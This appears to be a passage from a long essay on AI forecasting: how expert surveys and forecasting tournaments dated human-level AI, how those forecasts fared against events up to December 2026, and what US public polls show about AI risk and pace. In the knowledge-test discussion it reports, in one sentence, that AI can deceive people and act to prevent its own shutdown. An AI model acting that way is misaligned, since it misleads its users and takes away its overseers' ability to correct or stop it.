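Definitions are the usual explanation for differing forecasts, and they can matter a great deal within a single survey, as the 56 years between HLMI and FAOL in December 2024 show. Between surveys, however, the easier definition often gets the later date. LEAP leaves out physical work, ignores a tenth of the tasks and lets the machine cost five times as much as a person, while ESPAI's HLMI must do every task more cheaply than a person. LEAP's date should therefore be earlier than ESPAI's, but it is about fifteen years later. LEAP's higher standard of comparison, the 90th percentile, and the wait for the panel to agree may explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it.

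The safety leaders were asked almost the same question as ESPAI's respondents, but they gave a date of 2033 rather than 2098. Their organisers copied most of ESPAI's wording, including "Think feasibility, not adoption," but asked about more than 90% of jobs instead of all of them. That change may explain part of the gap, since the last tenth of jobs could take a long time to automate. However, several safety leaders said that physical jobs had already made their dates later, and one put that delay at only one to three years.

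When surveys are years apart, their dates explain much of the difference between their forecasts. ESPAI's forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. Forecasts from models also change with their date. Sarma and colleagues describe a model by Ajeya Cotra that estimates when computers will be powerful enough to train AGI by comparing them with the brain. In 2020 it gave a median of about 2050, and similar models with newer data give about 2030. However, the safety leaders and LEAP's experts answered within three months of each other, and their forecasts still differed by about 24 years.

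Panelists' forecasts seem to differ little by profession. After LEAP's first three waves, the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts two groups at a time, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. Only 20 of the panelists worked at a leading AI company, so this doesn't rule out that people at those companies think differently.

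Prior belief in the importance of AGI probably matters more. People who hold it are more likely to attend a safety summit, as they were to attend the AGI conferences that Müller and Bostrom polled. This selection explains why a group's dates are early, but it doesn't show that the dates are wrong, since people may join the field because they have seen good evidence.

Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Much of the spread would therefore remain even if all the experts agreed. An expert whose median is 2050 often thinks 2035 is quite possible, so two people with medians 20 years apart may have forecasts that largely overlap.

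Forecasters disagree most deeply about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one person thinks AGI needs 10 more years of progress at the current pace and another thinks it needs 40. If AI permanently doubles the pace, the waits shrink to 5 and 20 years. If the pace instead doubles every year, starting at twice the current pace in the first year, they shrink to about two and a half years and a little over four. Anyone who expects a strong loop will therefore expect AGI soon, almost regardless of how far away it seems today. This is why sensible people can see the same AI systems and still give forecasts that are decades apart.

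Most experts have not built such a loop into their forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median respondent in the 2023 ESPAI gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, while the AI Futures Project now expects an even more capable system in 2027. LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025, focused on this mechanism. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the top AI companies' value per employee to grow by about 40% by 2030, far less than one would expect if AI were about to replace the researchers.

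People who do expect a loop disagree about what might slow it. One possible limit is computing power, because researchers still need large experiments to test new ideas. Another is research taste, or skill at choosing which ideas to try, which Lifland and colleagues treat as the main thing AI systems still lack as researchers. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Sarma and colleagues also describe a model by Tom Davidson in which even partial automation speeds up further automation. Under a wide range of assumptions in that model, AI could go from slightly helping researchers to replacing them within a few years.

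The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these forecasts rest on tasks that are too tidy. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, but many tasks in real research can't be marked that way. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

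Naam's analysis is the best evidence against a 2027 date, but it doesn't quite contradict METR's. Naam measures how much AI can do alone at OpenAI, while METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models improve, largely from well-specified tests. AI that can't finish a long project by itself can still make a research team much faster by doing the short parts. But a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do the long projects too, and a straight line through test scores doesn't show that AI will be able to. Naam had little to say about Anthropic because it has not released comparable data.

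## How the forecasts have fared against events up to December 2026

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed, though nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet. The surveys also asked about smaller achievements, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and many of those forecasts are now easy to check.

### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for the arrival of AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. The predictions most often put the arrival 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%).

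Predictors may choose a date twenty years off because it makes their work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little sign of this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They expected experts to be poor at predicting human-level AI anyway, because expertise grows through quick feedback and these predictors get none for decades.

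Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they had apparently used to identify experts recorded how each prediction was made, not who made it. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the figures by group. Among AI researchers' predictions, 27% were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 23% for more than 75 years ahead. The shares were 54% and 8% for AGI researchers, and 47% and 20% for futurists. The AGI researchers, rather than the AI researchers, therefore resembled the futurists, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

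They also noted that the 15 predictions that had already failed clustered around the same number of years ahead as the rest, and suspected that newer ones had the same biases. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date was fairly near. Someone who had said "fifty years" in 1970 could still have turned out to be right. A person who always says "twenty years" will also be right eventually. Twenty-year predictions made around 2010 point to about 2030, which seems more plausible now than it did then.

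### Essays, poker and laundry

The AI Impacts surveys are easier to mark because they also asked when specific tasks would become feasible.

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts six and a half years later. He judged that AI had publicly achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, against about 9 implied by the median forecasts. He also computed a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the task happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 2016 respondents scored 0.21, which is only modestly good. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.26, and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. This suggests that, as of early 2023, the forecasts were not generally too early or too late, although text and coding had advanced faster than expected and games and robotics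 more slowly.

The blogger Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged the 2016 forecasts similarly and the 2022 forecasts much more harshly. By his count, AI had done nine of the tasks by 2023, all earlier than the 2022 respondents expected. They had given eight of these less than a 10% chance of happening by then. Some had happened before the survey. The poker program Pluribus beat professionals in 2019, the year the 2016 respondents had named, but the 2022 respondents still forecast that achievement for 2027. ChatGPT, released a few months after the survey closed, could do five more tasks that they had expected to be four to ten years away.

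The table gives median years for a 50% chance, as Alexander lists them, except for the last row.

| Task | 2016 forecast | Later forecast | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 (in 2022) | 2019 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 (in 2022) | 2023 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 (in 2022) | 2021 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 (in 2022) | 2022 |
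| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 (in 2022) | Not by early 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players from video of the screen | 2020 | 2025 (in 2022) | Not by early 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 (in 2022) | Not by early 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2027 (in 2022) | By 2026, judging by much harder results |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose them | 2066 | 2037 (in 2022) | Proofs in 2026; choosing them is less clear |
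| Solve a long-unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | After 2047 (in 2023) | September 2026 |

Scoring the forecasts takes some judgment. Levermore counted the history essay milestone as unmet, while Alexander counted it as met. Alexander's two tables give different results for speech transcription and for making a video of a scene from a new angle. 80,000 Hours dates AI's ability to write simple Python code to 2023 or 2024 instead of 2021, and puts the 2022 forecast for it at around 2027, probably because it used the combined curve instead of the median. On any of these readings, the 2022 respondents expected slower progress in text and code than actually occurred.

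Alexander suspects that the field did so much worse in 2022 than in 2016 because people answer with a number of years rather than a date. Whenever they are asked about a task that sounds hard but possible, they say "five to ten years". Someone with a fixed date in mind would have repeated it in 2022, while someone with a fixed number of years in mind would have given a date six years later. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two. Grace and colleagues likewise found that forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later since 2016. If Alexander is right, the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck, because the number of years people habitually give happened to suit the period that followed.

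A task can be late because it was hard or because few people worked on it. In 2016 the median respondent was 90% sure that AI would be able to master Angry Birds by 2022, but perhaps no rich laboratory cared enough about the game to find out whether it could. A machine that folds laundry would be worth a great deal of money, so its lateness is better evidence that robotics was harder than researchers thought.

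### Two Millennium Prize problems in three months

The theorem question required AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with the theorems itself. The 2023 survey added a harder task, in which AI receives a list of long-unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solves one without further human input. The combined forecast placed this task later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it dated to 2047.

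That order can be defended, even though it looks absurd if HLMI covers every task. No human worker had solved these problems, so a machine could beat people at everything they do and still fail at them. Respondents apparently thought of solving them as beyond all human work.

AI did it in under three years. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) lists the steps. In May 2026 a language model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about unit distances, and in August OpenAI announced ten AI-generated advances in mathematics and computer science. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, came on 8 September, and OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems on 6 October. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that dates from 1859, followed in November. Brandenberger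 and her co-authors, who are young mathematicians, write that the progress came faster than most of them were prepared for.

It is less certain that AI has fully met the theorem task. The task includes asking questions, and most of these results settled questions that people had asked. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would also propose new conjectures and useful definitions. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible. He compares Niels Abel, who proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, who explained why and so changed algebra. In his view, AI could produce any number of proofs like Abel's without producing a theory like Galois's. That is a fair point about the future of mathematics, but the Millennium Prize question required only a solution.

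The 2016 forecast for theorems was also less bad than its headline year suggests. In Levermore's table, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2066 but a 10% chance by 2026. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't show that the forecast was poorly calibrated. The Putnam forecast was worse, because it didn't reach even a 10% chance until 2031.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date. They distinguished "grind", which takes hard work and money and is fairly predictable, from insight, which isn't. They were right that the date was hard to foresee, but their distinction now looks less clear. OpenAI reportedly used as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing on Navier–Stokes, so a company may be able to buy some of the progress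 that used to depend on one person's good idea.

### The 2022 tournament and LEAP

Researchers who publish at AI conferences are not trained forecasters, so superforecasters might do better. The tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022 allows a comparison. It had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened in AI.

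| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but the real figure must be much lower because the multiplication assumes that the results were independent, and general progress in language models drove all four.

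The participants overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and carbon capture from the air to grow far more than it did. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. On average, individual participants failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, and even their combined forecasts did not clearly beat it.

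The institute found no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential threats, so accuracy did not help identify whose views on long-run risk to adopt. On timing, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median date for "advanced AI" of 2046 among domain experts and 2060 among superforecasters. The early results slightly favour 2046, but only nine domain experts answered that question.

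One-year forecasts have done better. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which gave some respondents an advantage.

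The LEAP panel's forecasts of METR's benchmark have fared less well. In the wave that opened on 20 April 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The longest at that point was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, before the wave closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth expected by the end of the year had come within 18 days. The forecasts are for the longest time reached, so the final result can't be lower than that measurement, and any better model would raise it.

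The experts' longer forecast, that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, is harder to defend. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, while going from 3.4 to 8 by 2030 means doubling roughly every three years. Superforecasters, who forecast 2028, expected a milder slowdown. The first benchmark measurement after the question opened showed no slowdown. There could be a good reason for progress to slow as much as the experts expected, and Naam's data on real work at OpenAI do show slower growth than METR's trend, but the question was about the benchmark.

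### What a forecaster should change

These results justify earlier dates for mathematics and coding. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can train AI on millions of attempts and know which ones succeeded. Where success can be checked this way, forecasters should give much more probability to early arrival. Respondents' median forecasts in 2022 were off by more than a few years, and they had considered most of what happened very unlikely to happen so soon.

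The same correction does not apply to forecasts for laundry or house wiring. HLMI arrives only when AI can do every task on the list. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master all desk work by 2040 and all physical work by 2047. If desk work now looks likely by 2030, the date for HLMI is still 2047, unless AI that can do research that well also speeds up robotics. It may well do so, but showing that takes more than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

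Anyone who put HLMI far off because AI seemed a long way from doing research mathematics no longer has that reason, and should still raise their estimate of the chance of HLMI in the next ten or fifteen years. The long tail of their forecast depends on the slowest tasks, so it should change much less. Most published surveys don't yet reflect the progress in mathematics. ESPAI's respondents last answered in December 2024, and the LEAP wave on AGI closed in May 2026, four months before the Navier–Stokes solution.

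Three habits would help forecasters with any of these questions. They could check what AI can already do, which would have prevented the 2022 respondents' mistake about poker. They could start from the current trend and write down a reason before departing from it. They could also keep their old answers, because someone who said "ten years" in 2016 and says it again in 2026 may be repeating the answer without having reconsidered it.

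Events have hardly tested the forecasts of human-level AI. The 2016 ESPAI gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so its absence at the end of that year was the outcome the survey considered 90% likely. The 2023 survey gave the same 10% chance by 2027. If HLMI has not arrived by then, that will be almost no evidence against the survey's median of 2047, but if it has, nearly everyone's median will have been too late.

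## 2018 to 2026: what the public expects, fears and wants

In 2018 the American public expected human-level AI 35 years sooner than AI researchers had in 2016. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report for GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford University, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 US adults how likely high-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The report's chapter on timelines, *High-level machine intelligence*, gives the median answers as 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the method from ESPAI, a survey of AI researchers, they got a 50% chance by 2026. The researchers in the 2016 ESPAI had given 2061 for the same probability.

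### Earlier dates, smaller expectations

Part of the gap could come from different definitions. Zhang and Dafoe's HLMI only has to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, while ESPAI's must beat human workers at every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this mattered much, partly because they had found similar results in a 2017 pilot survey that, they wrote, used ESPAI's definition. But the pilot's wording, which they print in full, describes computers with "the intelligence of an average human being". That is, if anything, an easier standard to meet than their own, so the pilot doesn't settle the question. Toby Walsh's 2017 survey is better evidence for their view, because he gave experts and non-experts the same definition and the two groups' dates still differed by 22 years.

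Guesswork probably explains some of the rest. People who have no idea how likely something is often answer "fifty-fifty", and anyone who did so for 2028, the nearest date on the form and only ten years away, was not predicting anything. The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering gave a similar median for 2028 (50%) but only 73% for 2068, so they differed from everyone else mainly in seeing a greater chance that HLMI would not arrive by 2068.

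Respondents to later polls gave dates just as early. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies the moral status of AI, questioned 3,500 Americans for its AIMS survey, in one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023 the median respondent expected AGI within two years and sentient AI within five. These dates are hard to interpret because the survey did not define AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. Some respondents may have taken "AGI" to mean a better ChatGPT, which they had good reason to expect soon.

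In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 US adults that defined the kinds of AI it asked about. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected "expert-level AI" within two years and 49% expected "superhuman AI" within five. The full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), defines superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks".

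The answer options may have made these dates earlier. Apart from "never" and "not sure", respondents could choose "already exists", 1–2 years, 3–5, 6–10, 11–20 or more than 20. Four of those six options fall within ten years, so a respondent with no view who picked one near the middle would have given a fairly early date.

LEAP's public panelists seem to expect much less from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the spring of 2026, the median member of the public expected that by 2037 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, seven years later than the median expert did. The public's forecast for the end of 2026 was three-hour tasks, close to the experts' forecast. Going from three hours to eight over the following decade means doubling about once every seven years, which would be far slower than recent progress.

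The public also expects less impact from AI than experts do. On Nate Silver's scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8, the public's average rating for AI in 2040 was 7.25, barely changed from 7.18 nine months earlier and well below the experts' average.

The public expects human-level machines sooner than experts do, but expects less from AI when asked about a measured ability or about AI's effect on the world. If half of Americans thought that AI would outperform the best humans at virtually everything by 2030, it would be strange for them to rank it, ten years later, only slightly above credit cards. The two polls used different samples, so respondents may not have contradicted themselves. Still, the early dates probably reflect how people answer questions about unfamiliar machines more than what they expect to happen.

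### Why the public likes the prospect less

In a Pew Research Center study published in 2025, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. LEAP asked a similar question in 2026 and found a smaller gap, with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expecting a positive effect.

The expert results in the two studies are almost identical, but the results for the public differ by 25 points. Some of that gap may come from the answer options. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that her team often includes "not sure" as an option, and that on some questions the share choosing it reaches the low 20s per cent. People who agree to take repeated surveys about AI may also be more interested in it, and more positive about it, than most. Pew's later work shows no sign that the public has become more positive about AI. In Pew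 Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), more adults expected AI to have a negative effect than a positive one, both on society and on themselves, although roughly one in four used a chatbot every day.

The public and the experts disagree more about AI's benefits than about its harms. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their 2024 survey of AI researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers, but 36% of the public, said AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives. But both groups' top three concerns were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. After those, the public worried about worse customer service, and the researchers about people spending less time with each other.

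LEAP's results follow a similar pattern. About 73% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public, and 58% thought it would help people make difficult decisions, compared with 37%. Nearly equal shares of experts (68%) and the public (67%) thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

Low expectations of AI are consistent with disliking it. Someone who thinks AI will stay roughly as it is has no reason to expect it to cure cancer, but can still expect fake videos, fraud and maddening customer service, which require nothing cleverer than present systems. This person expects most of the harms but few of the benefits that experts look forward to. The same pattern appears across LEAP's three groups, where the public expects the slowest progress and is the least positive, while the superforecasters expect the fastest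 and are the most positive (69.8%).

Not everyone fits this pattern. The safety leaders who met in February 2026 expected AGI sooner than LEAP's panelists did and feared it far more. Experts may also be hopeful for reasons that have little to do with forecasts, since people who think AI is harmful seldom choose to build it, and those who build it often earn a good living from it.

### Superhuman AI and human extinction

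The Future of Life Institute also found that 64% of adults wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable. According to Bryson Gillette, this includes 30% who said never. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. In the AIMS survey, 63% had supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

The institute isn't a neutral sponsor, because it published its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence in the same month. The poll was fairer than that suggests. Respondents read that people disagree about whether to develop such AI, and they rated lists of both benefits and risks. But they also read in the description that "many AI researchers" believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Some do, but the typical ESPAI respondent thought this unlikely even within two years. Most people polled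 don't seem to have believed the claim, since few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

Several polls have asked directly about extinction. The table draws on SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post that reports Yahoo's poll; The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), in which the magazine reports its own poll; The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which reports a survey for Politico; and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The YouGov figure for March 2025 comes from the Future of Life Institute.

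| Asked | For whom | Sample | What people agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | YouGov | US adults | Concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race | 37% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo, by YouGov | 1,770 adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
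| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico, by Public First | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The polls in this column used different wording, so their results don't form a trend. The Yahoo and Argument polls both asked whether the disaster was likely, and the share who said it was fell by half in about eight months, even as AI became much more capable. Opinion may have changed a little, but the wording probably explains most of the drop. "Destroy humanity" can suggest the ruin of human life as we know it, or even of human decency, whereas "go extinct" can hardly mean anything but death. Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to agree with, because someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned".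 Just over half of the 73% who said they were concerned chose "very concerned".

In Politico's poll, 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In 2018, 12% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents chose "extremely bad" when asked about HLMI. Both figures are shares of people who picked one answer, not the probability that the public assigns to human extinction. Researchers in ESPAI spread probabilities across several outcomes, so their answers can't be compared directly with these poll results.

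People worry at least as much about humans misusing AI as about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from the same month, in which most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people.

### Slower, but not stopped

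Americans have a steadier opinion about pace. In two 2026 polls, most said AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports the February poll, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the autumn poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

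| Answer | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, reported October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | None reported |

Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone in that poll chose one. The share who said "too fast" was nearly the same in both polls, which suggests that people without a firm view choose "about right" or "too slow" when they have to answer, and that the majority for "too fast" doesn't depend on them. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast" in the AP-NORC poll. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

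Americans' answers about the pace of AI development depend on the options a poll gives them. When Politico's pollsters asked whether to pause or continue, 48% chose a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down, while only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. The Future of Life Institute found 64% in favour of an "immediate pause", but it asked only whether people supported or opposed that policy, which usually produces higher numbers than a choice between several policies. The typical American therefore seems to want development to slow down, a more cautious position than AI researchers took in December 2024, when only 34% preferred a slower pace.

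The AP-NORC poll and the September polls came out after staff at AI companies had publicly warned of extinction and company leaders had called for a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news about companies wanting to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

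General attitudes hardly changed, however. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, a difference that could be chance in a sample of this size. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. SmarterArticles argues that belief in extinction from AI rose in September, but no pollster seems to have asked the same question before and after.

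Figures from other countries are scarcer. Politico's September survey covered 12,407 adults in six countries. *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, from the Russian news site 72news.ru, lists 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France, 47.7% for the United States and 45.1% for Germany. The site presents these as the shares who see a risk from uncontrolled AI, but they are most likely the shares who wanted a pause. The American figure matches the 48% who wanted a pause, not the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk, and the site's figure for Spain (39.8%) is for people who wanted development to continue. If so, Americans are not unusual, and the five countries lie within six points of one another.

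### How much thought lies behind the answers

About half of the Americans surveyed by the Future of Life Institute said they had thought about AI's long-term impact on society with some frequency. This is a poor measure of how many people have considered where AI leads, because "long-term impact" covers jobs, schools and electricity bills as well as superintelligence. For the same reason, the figure can't be compared directly with the 2023 ESPAI, in which roughly 40% of researchers had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

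Bryson Gillette also asked adults 16 questions about what AI can already do. About a quarter answered 12 or more correctly, and 15% answered seven or fewer correctly. Most knew that AI can recommend films and translate. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown, which is important for whether people can control it.

Among respondents who scored well on the knowledge test, 72% wanted superhuman AI never developed or developed only once proven safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. The test partly measures caution, because someone who has read about AI deceiving its users will score a point and will probably also be worried, so the gap doesn't by itself show that knowledge makes people cautious. By contrast, 46% of people who described themselves as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development.

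Some answers look hasty. Two thirds of respondents called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 61% said the same of a "transformation of human society and values". One would expect a larger gap between the two. Among low scorers, only 48% thought extinction was a good reason. Some of them may have been indifferent to extinction, but more likely they were confused by a question that asked whether a risk was a "good" or "bad" reason not to do something. AI and machine learning workers backed heavily regulated development more than any other approach, but 52% of them supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

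Few voters who think extinction from AI is likely treat AI as a political priority, as they presumably would if they had thought hard about it. In The Argument's poll, 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their two most important issues, while about 2% thought it likely and did. In total, only 6% of voters ranked AI that high, so most of them were worried about something else, such as jobs. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect in their own lives. Yam likewise says that AI isn't front of mind for most people, though 95% have heard at least a little about it.

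In March 2026, Gallup asked Americans to rate a fixed list of 16 domestic concerns. AI was not on the list, so respondents couldn't have named it. The survey therefore doesn't support SmarterArticles' claim that Americans don't mention AI at all when pollsters ask about their worries. People's actions are better evidence of their concern. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

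Voters can sincerely believe something about AI and still give it low priority. They may think that no politician can do anything about it, or have more urgent concerns, such as paying rent. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up *The Terminator* and said, "I don't know where it's going to land." Many people seem to think of superhuman AI in a similar way, as something from a film they remember and a worry they can't do much about.

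Karger and others found that the wording of the question changed college graduates' estimates of the risk almost a millionfold, which is like the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Many respondents evidently had no particular number in mind, even though graduates ought to be more comfortable with odds than most people. The low answers aren't necessarily the right ones, since seeing the odds of very unlikely events first could have pulled estimates down too far.

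Arguments can also change people's estimates, although a short message may do very little. GovAI reports that in an experiment within the 2018 survey, a message about AI's threat to humanity did not affect Americans' preferences about military investment in AI or cooperation with China.

An hour of discussion at Harvard in March 2026 had more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience joined in. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, assuming that companies proceed largely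 unimpeded.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each band, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

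The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its answers can't be generalized to the public. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote the study, and some people may have felt obliged to give him a higher number, even anonymously.

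Before the talk, people who knew little about the arguments gave much the same estimates as people who knew them well. The newcomers already thought human extinction was about as likely as not, but they had yet to hear most of the arguments, so something else had probably persuaded them.

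## September to December 2026: warnings from inside AI companies and the proposals that followed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 100 million views within days, and newspapers ran front-page stories about human extinction.

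### What insiders say in private

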